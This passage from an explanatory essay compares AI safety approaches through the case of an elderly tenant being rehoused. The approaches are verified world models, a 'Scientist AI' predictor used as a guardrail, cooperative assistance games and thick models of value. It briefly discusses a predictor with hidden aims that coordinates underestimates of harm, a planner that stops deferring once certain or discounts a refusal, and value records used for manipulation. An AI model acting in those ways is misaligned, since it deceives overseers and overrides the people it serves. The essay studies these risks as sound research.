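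The AI may not need to predict what people will do, either. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could specify a set of things a person might do, and the verifier could check that the system is safe whichever one she does. An engineer might be able to prove that a heating controller never overheats the house, whichever windows the tenant opens. This is a good way of serving someone without understanding her, but it is less useful for deciding whether she should move. The set would have to include both her settling in happily and her being miserable, and the advice depends on which is more likely.

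The specification supplies the human perspective. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A handwritten rule about humidity would be at level 3. At level 4, the specification can use neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. A designer could then pair a physical world model with a learned concept of harm, but this would reintroduce part of the human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

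The people who write the specification have to foresee the harm of losing the neighbour's knock, but they don't have to think of the knock itself. They could require that any tenant who falls gets help within a day. The world model would then have to include the neighbour, because it has to cover every effect relevant to the specification. But if the writers think only of damp and stairs, the verifier can give a flawless proof that the move is safe, and an officer who sees it may stop asking questions.

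One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples has this kind of gap. Their household robot must avoid harming people and adapt to their needs, but the world model they sketch for it covers only the layouts of homes, household tasks and the robot's own constraints. The sketch may leave out people only because it is brief, since their self-driving car example does include models of people and their preferences. They also expect AI to help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two drafts disagree, but this would not help if both drafts left out the neighbour.

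As of 2024, this was a research agenda with a few applications that looked achievable soon, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Those applications are much easier to specify than the care of an elderly woman.

### Questions for a predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that answers questions about what is true or likely and has no goals in the world. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate probabilities. They argue that a system can model agents, including people, without being an agent itself. Kumar and Garrabrant would keep a system that might manipulate people from modelling them, whereas Bengio and colleagues would let it model people but remove the goals that might lead it to misuse the model.

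The Scientist AI's design is well suited to interpreting the tenant's shifting excuses. It separates the fact that someone wrote or said something from whether it is true, and looks for causes of the statement, including the person's intentions. It would treat "The flat is too small" as evidence to explain, and one explanation could be the tenant's fear of losing her neighbour. Explaining statements this way requires a model of mental states, which the Scientist AI would have if it learned to do this.

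As a guardrail on another AI, it would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if this probability was too high. Suppose the other AI wants to book the tenant's removal van, the rule is "do not harm tenants", and the threshold is 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

| What "harm" means | Weight | Chance that the move violates the rule |
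|---|---|---|
| Physical injury in the move | 0.95 | 1% |
| Losing people she relies on | 0.05 | 80% |

A weighted average would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 5%, and the guardrail would allow the van booking. But the chance of violating at least one interpretation is at least 80%, so the guardrail blocks it. Leaving her in the damp house probably violates some plausible interpretation too. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to refer difficult cases to people, who would then have to weigh the harms.

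Here, the predictor has to recognise the unlisted harm, and it may well, since people have written a lot about old people who fall and lie undiscovered. But it also needs to know, or at least suspect, that the neighbour calls every day. If it doesn't, or if it never considers an interpretation of "harm" that covers the loss, it will report a low risk and the move will go ahead.

The 2025 paper made its argument without equations. By July 2026, researchers at several universities and LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, had formalised it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that allows more than a specified amount of harm when used with its guardrail. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue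 that such coordination is rare before training and that training does not directly encourage it.

If the assumptions hold, this eases the worry that a predictor might have hidden aims of its own. It is less reassuring about the tenant, because a perfectly honest predictor could still miss the knock. *AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the predictor as one safeguard alongside independent verification and operational controls.

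### Asking and deferring

An AI in an *assistance game* gets the human perspective from the person herself as events unfold. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the version that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, a person and an AI share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The AI can do well only by finding out what she wants, which gives it a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction.

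Suppose the planner thinks there is an 80% chance that moving would be worth 10 points to the tenant and a 20% chance that it would cost her 30. (These numbers are invented too.) If it moves her without asking, the expected gain is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Suppose instead that it asks, which costs her 1 point in bother, and moves her only if she would benefit. If she answers correctly, the expected gain is

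0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

so it should ask. But if the planner were certain that moving was worth 10 points to her, asking would only reduce the gain to 9, and it would go ahead without her. So it defers to her only while it thinks it might be wrong and that she can correct it.

Under this approach, her refusal can protect her from harms that nobody has identified. She may never have thought of the neighbour's knock as a safeguard, but if she says no for some other reason, or for none she can state, she keeps it. The planner can respect her refusal without understanding it. The approach also fits the evidence that we learn more by asking people than by imagining their point of view.

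It works badly when the tenant says yes without having thought about the knock. Neither she nor the planner has recognised the harm, so the planner moves her with her full agreement. It can also go wrong when she says no, because the planner still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption about how her answers relate to what she wants. If the planner assumes she refuses things when confused, it may discount her refusal. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many problems with learning rewards from behaviour also affect these games.

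### Thick models of value

The last approach gives the system a detailed representation of what people care about and why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions lose this information as they pass it along. A social media platform reduces a person's desire for connection to an engagement statistic, and then to quarterly revenue. The council could similarly record the tenant's wish to stay among people who know her as "offer refused".

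Edelman and colleagues criticize two common ways of representing values. A preference ranking can record that someone prefers a house to a flat, but not why. Written principles such as "be helpful" can express more, but don't settle how they should be applied. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, the AI could interpret "be helpful" as giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

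One proposal is to use *thick models of value*, which restrict what counts as a value and represent how values support one another, without specifying which values people should have. Such a model could include only what people consider part of living well and leave out whatever is merely a means to something else.

Their main example is a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to, on the authority of the Bible. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to experienced mentors and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether following one value instead of another would make someone wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral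 graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it is evidence that people accepted the result, not that the graph captured what was good for the girl.

A thick model might catch the harm to the tenant even if nobody had listed it. Suppose an interviewer had learned that she values living near people who would notice if something were wrong. The system could then check whether the flat has such neighbours. But if she and the interviewer never identified this value, the system would have a detailed and convincing account of her values that left out the one that mattered. The filter might also remove this value, because a morning knock can easily look like a habit, or like a means to safety rather than a value.

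Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about manipulation is especially relevant here, because a record of what someone cherishes and why would be very useful for manipulating her. Edelman and colleagues want these records to be open to inspection and challenge, so the tenant could at least correct hers. They leave open how to tell whether an AI is helping someone think through a moral decision or subtly manipulating her. In late 2025, they described thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.
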